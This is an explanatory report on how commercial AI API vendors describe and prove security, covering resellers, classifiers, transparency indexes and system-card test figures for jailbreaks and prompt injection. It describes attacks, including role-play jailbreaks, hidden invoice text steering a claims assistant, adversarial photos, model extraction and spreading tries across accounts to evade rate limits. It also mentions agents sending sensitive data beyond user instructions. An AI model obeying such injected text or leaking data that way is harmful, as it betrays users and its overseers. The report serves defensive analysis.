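# How vendors describe and prove the security of commercial AI APIs

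## What a commercial AI API is and what can go wrong with it

A commercial AI API (application programming interface) is a paid service that lets a company's software use an AI model running on someone else's computers. The customer's program sends an input, such as a question or a photograph, and gets the model's output back. Image services label pictures, compare faces, flag nudity or draw new images from a description. Language services answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Many current models take both text and pictures. The customer pays by use and does not receive a copy of the model.

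Several kinds of vendor sell API access to AI models. A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains a model and sells access to it directly. A cloud host, such as Microsoft or Amazon, runs its own or other companies' models alongside its other computing services. A reseller passes requests on to a developer or a host. Vendors commonly tell customers that safeguards protect the service. A safeguard is any measure, inside or around a deployed model, that aims to stop attacks or misuse. A single request may pass through half a dozen safeguards run by different companies.

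### One request, there and back

Suppose an insurer has a website for reporting car damage. A claimant uploads two photographs and a repair invoice and asks what the policy covers. The insurer's software puts these into a request. The request also names the model to use and includes the insurer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), settings such as answer length, and a list of tools the model may use, such as a policy database look-up.

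That request can go straight to the model's developer or to a cloud host. Often it goes first to a reseller, also called a relay, router or gateway. Software developers use resellers to manage keys, cut costs, switch to another model when the first is down, and reach many models through one interface, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lists convenient payment and access to models unavailable in the customer's region.

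*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a router handles a request. The router checks the key it issued to the customer, picks one of its own accounts with a model provider, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. When the answer streams in, the router passes it to the customer and records how many tokens (the small units of text that vendors charge for) the exchange used.

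The reseller can read everything the insurer and the provider send each other through it, including any passwords, because one encrypted connection runs from the insurer to the reseller and a separate one runs from the reseller to the provider. A reseller may use this access to convert a request from one company's format to another's, but a dishonest one could also copy or change the exchange. The reseller also attaches its own account's key to the requests, so the provider's account checks apply to the reseller, and the insurer may be one of many customers behind that account.

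The host's first safeguards check the caller. An account check identifies whose key came with the request, and a rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given time. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, treats rate limits mainly as a way to slow down attackers' experiments. At one try a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 tries takes about a week. Attackers can get around the limit by spreading the tries over several accounts, or by finding a working input on a similar model elsewhere and sending only that input to the target.

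Next, an input classifier, which is a separate model, examines the content of the prompt or picture and blocks what it judges harmful. If the request passes, the main model processes it. This model's training is another safeguard, because after a first, general round, developers train it further to give acceptable answers and refuse harmful requests. An output classifier then checks the answer before the API returns it. These layers overlap on purpose, but Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, that such classifiers can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

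The host returns the answer by the same route the request took, through the reseller if there is one. It may also log the time, account, input, output and model version. Reviewing those logs later can reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single request, such as a long series of near-identical photographs from one account, each slightly closer to fooling the model. The host can then slow or suspend the account. Some vendors promise zero data retention, which means they keep no inputs or outputs after answering. This gives the customer more privacy but makes such patterns harder to detect.

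### The main attacks

Five attacks matter most for a service like the insurer's.

| Attack | Everyday example | Who suffers | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example: an altered input that a model misreads while a person would not | A claimant retouches a photograph so that the model scores a scratched door as a wrecked one | The customer who relies on the reading, and people its decisions affect | Chiefly image recognition; also text filters |
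| Jailbreak: a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards | A user invents a role-play to obtain a threatening letter that the chatbot would otherwise refuse to write | Whoever the output targets, and the vendor's reputation | Language services and image generators |
| Prompt injection: instructions hidden in material a model reads, which it then follows against its user's interest | Hidden text in a repair invoice tells a claims handler's assistant to recommend full payment | The user, and the user's employer | Language services, including those that read images |
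| Model extraction: copying a model's abilities or parameters by querying it many times | A rival submits thousands of photographs and trains its own model on the scores | The developer | Both |
| Theft of customer data | A reseller quietly keeps the letters that claimants send in | The customer, and the people in the data | Both |

Adversarial examples work because a model processes a picture as numbers, and a change too small for a person to notice can move those numbers across the boundary the model has learned between two labels. OWASP gives the examples of a doctored traffic sign, an e-mail carefully worded to avoid a spam filter, and an offensive forum post that gets past a language model acting as moderator after the poster changes a few words. A safety classifier, like that moderator, sorts inputs into allowed and forbidden, so an attacker can target it in the same way.

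Jailbreaks often succeed because safety training covers fewer kinds of input than general training. The attacker looks for a phrasing that the model understands but that its safety training didn't cover. Vassilev and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than one that works on a single request.

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in prompt injection a third party plants the instructions and the user is usually the victim. Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through one channel, so the text of an invoice and an order from the insurer reach it as the same kind of input. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. They call the attack *indirect* prompt injection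 and use "direct" for users who override the developer's instructions. Real cases can straddle the categories. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes a customer who talked a car dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1. In that case the user was the attacker and the dealer was the target.

A company that copies a model by querying it only needs a model that behaves much like the original, not the original's exact parameters, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as out of reach. The copy saves the cost of development. It also lets an attacker practise without rate limits or logging before trying the original.

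Customer data can be stolen without tricking the model, for example by a reseller that stores conversations or an intruder who gets into a host's logs. The model can also leak data when an injected instruction makes it send out what it has read, or when a user gets it to repeat the system prompt, which some companies regard as a trade secret.

### What an outsider can see

Customers and independent researchers see only what goes into the service and what comes out, which security researchers call black-box access. If the claimant's question is refused, the refusal may have come from the reseller, the input classifier, the model's training or the output classifier, and the insurer often cannot tell which. If an answer comes back, a classifier may have checked and passed it, or no classifier may have run. The model name on the answer does not prove which model wrote it because, as Wu and colleagues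 point out, a reseller controls both that name and the invoice. The answer also does not show whether anyone stored a copy of the conversation.

A successful attack from outside therefore shows that the safeguards let that attack through on that day, but even a thousand failed attempts don't rule out other attacks that would work. Vassilev and colleagues caution that evaluations may underestimate what someone with more time, resources or luck could find. Xie and colleagues point out that a reseller could tamper with answers only when a chosen keyword or tool name appears. An auditor with a limited set of probes would see nothing wrong.

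Vendors have reasons for hiding how their systems work. The model is an expensive asset, and concealing some details improves security. OWASP advises vendors to round or withhold a model's confidence scores, because an attacker can use them to learn whether a small change to an input is working. It adds that this can be a fragile defence on its own. When vendors withhold details, customers have difficulty distinguishing those with good security reasons from those with little security to describe.

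### Who is responsible for what

Microsoft divides an AI application into three layers. The platform layer runs the model and filters its inputs and outputs. The application layer is the software around the model, here the insurer's claims page and any databases and plug-ins the insurer connects. The usage layer covers users' accounts and devices and the rules they work under. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, so a company that buys a finished assistant leaves most of the security to the vendor, while a company that builds its own product on an API becomes responsible for securing the application layer.

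The boundary between the platform company's duties and the customer's is less clear than in the diagram. The platform company may leave some controls for the customer to configure, and Microsoft lists "enabling controls" among the customer's duties. A platform may therefore have a filter that does not protect a customer who never turned it on.

CoSAI works through a case similar to the insurer's, in which a prompt injection gets past a chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model's developer is responsible for its susceptibility to injection and for documenting its known weaknesses. The host is responsible for isolating customers' processes from one another to contain the damage. Whoever built the chatbot is responsible for the input checks and access limits that should have protected the data. The company that deployed it is responsible for deciding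 what the chatbot could reach and for responding to the incident. An insurer that wrote its own claims page would be both builder and deployer, which seems to me the usual situation for API customers.

The framework also lists the evidence each party should produce. For example, the developer should provide the results of attack tests, and the host should provide a summary of penetration tests and an auditor's report on its security controls. The framework leaves penalties to law and contracts. None of its eight roles is specifically for resellers (the closest, platform provider, includes "model API services"), so a customer who buys through a reseller would benefit from a contract that specifies who is responsible for what. The company that deals with the public may still have to pay. CoSAI cites a Canadian ruling that made an airline pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted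 its bereavement policy.

### Four claims about a safeguard

"We protect our models against jailbreaks" can mean several things, and they need different evidence. For an input classifier, a vendor could be claiming any of these:

1. Existence: the vendor has a classifier that checks prompts for jailbreaks.
2. Coverage: the classifier checks the prompts that this customer sends to this model by this route.
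3. Effectiveness: the classifier stops a stated share of attacks under stated conditions.
4. Currency: the classifier that earned that figure is still running, with the same settings, today.

Coverage fails easily because a model keeps its training wherever it is hosted, but account checks, classifiers and logs depend on whoever runs the service. The same model may therefore have different protections when bought from its developer than when bought from a cloud host, and a reseller can send the request to a different model.

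A claim that a defence is effective should include a number and the conditions under which it was measured. The usual number is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal. This rate means little unless the reader knows which attacks the testers tried, how many attempts they allowed themselves, and whether the attacks were adaptive, meaning adjusted to the particular defence. The share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks should also be reported, because a classifier that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero. No one can currently replace such tests with a proof because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no counterpart to the formal security proofs of cryptography.

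A document is least able to show by itself that its claims are still current. Evaluations measure weaknesses "at a particular moment in time", as Vassilev and colleagues put it, and new attacks can appear a week later. The service changes too. OWASP tells operators to log new model versions, edited prompts and altered safeguards, any of which can make an earlier test result out of date. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 pairings of reseller and model after 11 to 18 days, seven had gained or lost a warning flag, though some of these changes may be noise in the test. Remote attestation, in which hardware issues cryptographic proof of the software running on a distant machine, can help show whether a claim is still current. As Xie and colleagues explain, it identifies the code but doesn't show whether the code is any good.

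## What vendors' documents say about protection

To find out which of these four claims a vendor is making, a customer has to start with the vendor's own documents. Terms of use set out the contract, a privacy policy covers what data the vendor keeps, and product documentation describes the controls programmers can switch on. Developers of large models also publish system cards, which report a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and some companies answer questionnaires from governments or researchers. Most of what these documents contain about protection supports the first claim, that a safeguard exists, and they offer much less evidence that it works.

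### One vendor's answers, sorted by claim

OpenAI's answers to a 2025 questionnaire are a useful example because they bring together statements from many of its documents. Researchers led from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) asked companies 100 questions about their flagship models (o3 for OpenAI). Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* prints each answer beside the researchers' verdict. OpenAI has since moved on to newer models, so the table shows the form such statements take, not what protects its customers now.

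| Subject | What OpenAI stated about o3 | Claim supported | What the statement leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | OpenAI trained the model to put system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages | Existence | How many jailbreaks this training stops |
| Photographs | OpenAI trained the model to refuse to identify a person from a picture | Existence | How the model copes with altered pictures |
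| Dangerous biology | The model refuses high-risk requests, and a monitor caught 98.7% of them in a simulated test | Existence and effectiveness | Whether the monitor also runs when another company hosts the model |
| Theft of the model | A company blog post describes secure infrastructure | Existence | How well the infrastructure withstands an intruder |
| Data retention | OpenAI keeps API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, and customers can ask for zero data retention on some parts of the API | Existence and some coverage | Whether a particular customer has it |
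| Updates | A dated version of a model stays fixed, while its general name moves to the newest release | Currency | Whether the safeguards around the model change |

The statement in the jailbreak row describes what OpenAI calls the Instruction Hierarchy, an order of priority for conflicting instructions. When the insurer's software calls the API, it sends the insurer's standing instructions as a developer message and the claimant's question as a user message. If the claimant types an order that contradicts the insurer's instructions, the model should follow the insurer's. The hierarchy, as OpenAI describes it there, has three ranks, and the text of an uploaded invoice isn't one of them, so the statement applies more directly to jailbreaks than to prompt injection.

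To test whether the training works, OpenAI compared the version of o3 it launched with versions that would answer anything, using questions about biological threats and simulated computer intrusions. The Stanford researchers gave it the point for measuring its mitigations (their word for measures that reduce a risk), but noted that the comparison didn't separately evaluate the instruction hierarchy or the refusal training. Although OpenAI reported figures for jailbreaks in its system card, a buyer who wants to know what the hierarchy contributes needs the success rate with and without it, which the comparison doesn't supply.

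A customer who buys o3 through a cloud host can't tell from OpenAI's disclosures whether they get the service that OpenAI tested. OpenAI did not name the five main channels through which customers reach o3, or state the numerical precision at which each channel runs the model. Hosts can lower a model's precision to save computing power, which may change its output.

OpenAI was more open about this gap in its later safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking, where it cautioned that certain figures "only capture the behavior of the model itself" and leave out the other layers of protection. It expected those layers to make violations rarer in live use. That seems plausible, since an extra filter can only remove bad answers, but the figures don't measure the effect of those layers. For someone who gets the model from another host, the model-only figure may be more useful than the expected rate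 in live use, because OpenAI's filters may not run there.

Data retention depends on the customer's own arrangements. On its privacy page for businesses, OpenAI tells API customers that they "can also request zero data retention" for eligible endpoints, the addresses at which an API offers particular functions. The insurer therefore has to request it and use an eligible endpoint. OpenAI may keep data from one company but not from another, even if both send identical photographs to the same model. OpenAI also reserves the right to keep data longer where the law requires it.

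OpenAI is fairly precise about when its models change. A customer who asks for a model by its general name gets each new release automatically, while one who asks for a dated version keeps that version until OpenAI retires it, with at least three months' notice. An insurer that has tested its claims assistant against doctored photographs would want the dated version, since a new release could invalidate the test results. OpenAI's promise covers the model but doesn't mention the classifiers and account checks around it.

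Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is a set of replies to a questionnaire drawn up under the G7 group of large economies. In it, Amazon states that it uses manual, automated and third-party testers to attack its most advanced models, and that security is one of the areas they cover. It also answers "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks. In both replies, Amazon again claims only that a practice exists, and an outsider could not use either reply to predict how an attack would go.

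### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Stanford questionnaire is part of an annual project that scores such statements. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover topics ranging from the training data and electricity used for a foundation model (a large model that serves many purposes) to the company's rules for using it. The team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. For six others, including Anthropic, the team searched the companies' public documents. Microsoft declined to take part, so it has no score.

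Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. They then sent each company its draft scores and let it correct errors or publish more information. The method is careful, and the scores are probably a good guide to what companies had made public by late 2025.

About 16 of the 100 indicators concern protection from attack, misuse or theft. The table gives the main results for four of the vendors that matter most to API customers and for Midjourney, the only company in the index whose flagship model produces images. Wan and colleagues published some of these results for each company and others only as subtotals, so the remaining entries were calculated by subtraction.

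| What the company disclosed | Amazon (Nova Premier) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | OpenAI (o3) | Midjourney (V7) | All 13 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of mitigations trained into the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 8 |
| Which risk each mitigation addresses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 5 |
| A measurement of the mitigations' effect | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | 3 |
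| The means for outsiders to repeat that measurement | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Measures against theft of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 8 |
| Protections in products and for customers (5 indicators) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 75% on average |
| Monitoring and reporting after release (7 indicators) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 43% on average |

The counts in the top four rows fall steadily, from eight companies to none. Eight companies list their mitigations, which amounts to saying that the mitigations exist. Three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) publish any measurement of their effect, and none releases the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the measurement. Google's account of how it releases models falls in the middle of this range. Google describes "constantly testing to ensure mitigations are working as intended" as it widens access. This is a claim about effectiveness,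 but Google gives no result, so it did not get the point for measured effects.

Published test scores can be out of date. IBM, which scored highest overall, included seven risk scores in its report, between 0.81 and 0.87 on a scale where higher is better. The scores that Wan and colleagues reproduce are labelled Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct, but the IBM model being assessed was Granite 3.3. The two versions may behave alike, but a customer of the newer model would be relying on a test of an older one.

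None of the 100 indicators directly covers which safeguards run on which route to the model. The closest one covers whether the developer offers "built-in or recommended mitigations" to companies that build on the model. A built-in filter protects the insurer from the first request, but a recommended one has no effect until the insurer's programmers install it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each earned all five points in this group, and the points don't distinguish built-in mitigations from recommended ones.

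All 13 companies publish terms of use, which is one of the few indicators they all satisfy. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because terms set out how liability passes between developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users, and a developer that has published them can better defend itself in court. Vendors therefore have a clearer interest in being explicit in their terms than in their other documents, and the terms largely specify who is liable for a failure.

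Data retention is less clear than the privacy policies suggest. The index covers how a company deletes customers' data and whether a deletion request also applies to the data it trains on. OpenAI passed, but Anthropic did not, because it left unclear how a request affects models already in training or planned. Wan and colleagues found a similar gap in the privacy policies of Amazon and Google. A general promise to delete data can therefore leave out the copy used for training, which is the hardest to delete, though these findings don't show that the companies train on an API customer's photographs.

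### Guarding the servers and guarding the model

Vendors' documents are generally stronger on infrastructure security, which covers the machines, networks and accounts behind a service, than on a model's resistance to adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection. These are separate matters, since a vendor can encrypt every file and restrict every employee's access and still sell a model that a clever prompt can fool. Infrastructure security is also an older discipline with settled routines.

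The index's indicator on theft, for example, covers how a company stops people from copying or releasing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A company can earn the point by encrypting the stored weights and managing the keys. This protects the file, but it doesn't stop a rival from copying the model by querying it, which is known as model extraction. Monitoring for suspicious queries would help against this, and the index accepts it as an answer but doesn't require it. A "yes" in the table above therefore doesn't show whether the vendor has any defence against model extraction.

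The subtotals show that the eight companies with this point are AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. AI21 Labs and IBM had publicly released the weights of their assessed models, so there was little left to steal from those models. Three of the five companies without the point (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) had also released theirs, so the missing answer matters less for them than it would for a company that sells access only through an API.

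The index makes the same division in incident reporting. A security incident is an outside threat to the service, such as a data breach or an attempt to overwhelm it with traffic. In a misuse incident, someone uses the model to do harm, for example in a hacking campaign. OpenAI got the point for security incidents. It described an encrypted channel for reports, staff on call at all hours, and a full analysis within five business days of recovery. The evidence for the five-day deadline was a note on one incident in June 2025, in which OpenAI promised an analysis within that time. OpenAI disclosed no comparable procedure for misuse incidents and scored zero for them.

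Wan and colleagues group these two indicators with five more on what happens after release. The five cover bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws; responsible disclosure policies, which set out how to report a flaw and when the reporter may publish it; legal protection for researchers; work with governments; and user feedback. Companies earned 43% of the points in this group on average. IBM earned all seven and Writer six, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none. OpenAI earned the point for its disclosure policy even though reporters must keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorises publication, and it earned the point for its bug bounty even though the bounty excluded jailbreaks.

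A company can also publish a lot about misuse without committing to do so. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, found no framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents. It did find that Anthropic regularly published detailed accounts of people trying to misuse its Claude models, including reports in March and August 2025. These accounts are valuable because they come from logs that nobody else can see. But without a rule for which cases the company publishes, readers can't tell how many it left out, or whether a year with few accounts also had few incidents.

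According to Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academic groups and civil-society groups, providers voluntarily report some security incidents, privately or in public, which helps others spot the same threat sooner. It also says that providers put more effort into collecting feedback about security than about broader safety. Providers do report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown.

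### Image services get less scrutiny

Eight of the 13 models in the index accept pictures as well as text, so the scores do cover services that handle both. However, OpenAI stated that o3 refuses to name the person in a picture or to draw unfounded conclusions about them. This guards against a user with bad intentions but does not stop a claimant from submitting a retouched photograph, because nothing in that request is forbidden.

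Midjourney is the only image generator in the index, and it disclosed almost nothing about protection. It scored zero on risks, mitigations and everything to do with monitoring after release. One company is too few to represent image services, and Midjourney, unlike Amazon or Google, sells mainly to individuals. Businesses tend to demand more paperwork, and the index's three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to other companies.

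Older, specialised recognition services, which label objects or compare faces, fall almost entirely outside this kind of scrutiny. The index scores each company's flagship foundation model. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) focuses on the company's Nova models, although it notes that Amazon develops and uses AI across many of its businesses. Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition service, is outside that focus. An insurer that runs claimants' photographs through such a service can't judge it by the score of the same company's language model.

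### What the fall from 58 to 40 means

The average score in the index dropped from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, which some summaries give as 40 and others as 41. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), written by members of the index team, presents this as a real deterioration but notes that the criteria had changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the rest became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point with any rough description of what its model could do, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

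The set of companies changed as well. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22 and pulled the mean down. For the nine companies in both editions, the published scores average about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. That six-point fall is much smaller than the seventeen-point fall in the overall mean, and it still mixes changes in what companies disclosed with changes in what the researchers asked. The share of contacted companies that submitted a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

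Cases where a company stopped saying something specific are better evidence of decline. In 2024 OpenAI met the indicator on enforcing its usage rules with a passage from its GPT-4 system card. The passage described automated detection, human reviewers, warnings, suspensions and bans, as well as staff investigations of odd patterns in API traffic to learn about new kinds of abuse. For o3, Wan and colleagues found far less, chiefly a note that the model could decline to call the image generator if a prompt might break the rules. Amazon said in 2024 that it would tell customers about new versions of its Titan models and give them time to move. In 2025 it said that it did not publicly disclose how it versions its Nova models, although its Bedrock platform labels each model with a life-cycle stage.

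These losses matter because they left customers with less information. Customers had learned from the first passage that someone was watching the traffic for attacks, and from the second that a tested model would not change without warning. The losses don't mean that OpenAI stopped watching, and I see no sign that it did.

Vendors may also publish documents late or not at all. According to the Stanford HAI summary, Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late, which led British lawmakers to raise questions about promises Google had made. It also reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Businesses that adopted either model at launch had to decide without these documents.

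### Promises to the White House

Another way to score vendors' documents is against the companies' own promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included having internal and external testers attack the models, protecting the weights, and encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and looked for public evidence dated through 2024.

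The 16 companies passed 53% of the tests on average, with scores ranging from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI). They did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored nothing. The three tests on this subject covered cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The average corresponds to about 8 passes out of a possible 48, all by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the vendors API customers are most likely to buy from.

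A zero in this study means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence that a company had kept its promise. Wang and colleagues say the company might still have kept it in private. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons for not describing how it catches disloyal employees. The researchers also concede that the commitment on weights is a poor fit for some signatories, which largely don't develop models. These points excuse some of the zeros, but a customer still can't tell a company that kept quiet from one that did nothing, and the White House had set up no mechanism for finding out.

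A company's score depends heavily on what it publishes. IBM scored zero on weight security at the end of 2024 and a year later had the transparency index's point for describing measures against theft, but it may have guarded its weights equally well throughout. Wan and colleagues report that their index prompted some companies to disclose such measures for the first time. The rise from five companies out of 16 to eight out of 13 is weak evidence that the industry improved its defences, because only six companies appear in both studies and IBM is the only one of them that went from nothing to a point. Three of the other companies with the point (AI21 Labs, Mistral and Writer) had never signed the White House commitments.

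The commitments also apply only to generative models more powerful than those that existed when the company signed. A service that recognises faces or scores car damage is not a generative model, so its vendor could keep all eight commitments without protecting it.

### Why a high score does not show that a service is secure

Researchers produce a transparency score by reading what a company has written and deciding whether it answers the question, without testing the company's defences. Under the Stanford criteria, a company gets the point on theft for describing specific steps to safeguard the weights or stating "that none are implemented". It can also earn points by stating that it has no bug bounty or no disclosure policy. This is a sensible rule for an index of transparency, since these admissions are useful to customers, but it means that a company with no defences can get the same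 score on those indicators as one with excellent defences.

A point may also rest on thin evidence. OpenAI received its point for theft because the researchers judged that a single blog post described relevant measures. They had no reason to check whether OpenAI had put those measures in place, and they could not have checked from outside.

A company's score depends heavily on how much effort it puts into answering. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose documents the team had to search. Part of the gap is probably because more open companies were more willing to take part, but part of it comes from information that companies published for the first time in their reports. After companies responded to their draft scores, the average rose by almost 10 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Those responses took a few weeks of e-mails and meetings and did not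 make any company's service harder to attack.

An overall score can mislead even about how much a company discloses on protection. About 16 indicators cover the subject, so a company could in principle score 84 while disclosing nothing about it. Writer scored 72 overall but earned only two of the five points for mitigations. OpenAI scored 35 overall and earned four, the same as IBM, which scored 95 overall. OpenAI lost most of its marks on training data, computing power and usage, which an insurer worried about jailbreaks can reasonably ignore. A buyer would learn more from the few indicators relevant to their own risk than from the total.

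Vendors sometimes argue that a low score can instead be a sign of good security, because publishing details helps attackers. Google told the researchers that figures on computing power, combined with other facts, could help outsiders reverse-engineer its models. This argument has some merit, but Google and Anthropic, which both cite security when they decline to answer other questions, did describe their protections against theft. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company can disclose this much with little or no harm to its security, and the two companies' disclosures support that conclusion.

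A specific statement gives readers something to check. If a vendor writes that it keeps prompts for 30 days or never alters a dated model, a customer can write that into a contract, a researcher may be able to test it, and an auditor knows what to look for. "We take security seriously" is too vague for any of these uses.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses expert reviewers to try to assess what companies do, beyond what they disclose. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance specialists reviewed evidence on nine companies, gathered up to 3 June 2026 and grouped under 37 indicators. Each reviewer graded the companies in six areas, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and Meta a D+. The three companies that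 failed were xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

The indicators overlap only partly with an API customer's concerns. They include safety benchmarks, outside testing before release, bug bounties, user privacy, the reporting of serious incidents, military work, whistleblowing and plans for preventing a catastrophe. None is devoted to adversarial images, prompt injection or model extraction. A company could therefore raise its grade by treating whistleblowers better, without making its API more resistant to these attacks.

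The panel also worked largely from the same sort of material as the other studies: model cards, research papers, benchmark results, and a survey that five of the nine companies returned. The benchmarks measure how models behave, but for much of the rest, the experts were judging the quality of companies' accounts of themselves. Unlike the Stanford scorers, they could mark down a promise they found unconvincing. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the seven experts disagreed.

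Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received their best mark for sharing information (B+, B- and B- respectively) and a C+ for assessing risks. These experts therefore rated the leading companies higher for publishing information than for most of the practices it describes. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with regular reports on how it disrupts malicious use, although OpenAI had disclosed no formal procedure on that subject to the Stanford team. The institute also concludes that reassuring public statements from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

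Amazon and Microsoft are not among the nine companies, so a business that buys an Anthropic or OpenAI model through either cloud host can look up a grade for the developer but not for the host.

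## The security figures vendors publish and how to read them

Some vendors also publish how often attacks on their models succeed. Most of these figures appear in system cards, and they are the main public evidence vendors offer that their safeguards work. Published success rates for prompt injection against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, include 0.21% and 8.5%. Both can be right because they come from different attacks and different ways of counting.

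OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers at least six tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection, and their designs differ in almost every respect.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Who attacked | Attempts | Safeguards around the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreak prompts about hacking | Attacker models | A fixed set, not adapted to Astra | Off | Astra refused 91.5% |
| Jailbreaks over several turns | Adaptive attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training | A rising budget, where one success beats the model | Off | Better than earlier models |
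| Search for new jailbreaks | OpenAI's automated attackers, with inside information | Not stated | On | Attackers found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then mitigated |
| Outside jailbreak testing | Four private organisations, with some inside information | Not stated | On | No jailbreak met OpenAI's criteria |
| Internal test of indirect prompt injection | GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per query | Not stated | 0.21% of attacks succeeded |
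| External test of indirect prompt injection | Attacks from contests run by the security company Gray Swan | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% chance of at least one success |

### Jailbreak tests on the bare model

Language models instructed to find jailbreaks wrote the prompts for the first test in the table. The prompts also covered biology and violence, and Astra refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the prompts in those areas. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, refused 59% of the hacking prompts and only 5.8% of the prompts in one of the biology categories.

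Part of that gap probably comes from the choice of prompts. OpenAI told the attacker models to get past earlier GPT models, so the set is weighted towards prompts that beat those models. A newer model should therefore score higher even if it is no more robust. OpenAI notes in the card that the older models' low scores are "expected" for this reason. In *Path to Astra*, posted two days before the card, OpenAI had offered 91.5% against 59% as evidence of Astra's robustness.

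Astra's own score is better evidence than the comparison. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training. To reach 91.5% overall, Astra must have refused at least 83% of those prompts, even if it refused every prompt from the familiar attackers. OpenAI gives a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4%, which is about the width that a few hundred prompts would produce. The interval accounts for chance in the selection of prompts of this kind, but not for kinds of attack missing from the set.

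For GPT-5.2, in December 2025, OpenAI also made a test harder by taking a public set of jailbreak prompts and dropping those that all its models handled safely. It traced some of one model's apparent failures to the grader, the system that decides whether an answer is harmful. A score therefore depends on the prompts and the grader as well as the model, which is why OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different system cards.

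The second test in the table is closer to a real attack because the attacker reads each answer and changes its approach over several turns. If the attacker is allowed 50 attempts, for example, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands all 50.

Both tests ran on the bare model, without the classifiers that OpenAI uses in its live service. Safeguards can also vary between OpenAI's own APIs. One of Astra's new safeguards monitors agents (models that take actions with tools) for behaviour outside the user's instructions, such as sending sensitive data without permission. OpenAI doesn't apply this monitor to Astra in its Chat Completions API. The monitor does run in the Responses API, but it can't automatically pause a conversation there if the customer's requests lack a persistent identifier.

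The flagship's score isn't a reliable guide to a cheaper model's. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family, refused 73.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, while Astra, the flagship, refused 97.3%.

The image tests in these cards also measure refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol responded safely to between 97.5% and 99.9% of forbidden requests that combined text and images. As with o3, this does not show how the model responds to a retouched photograph.

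### Attacks on the whole service

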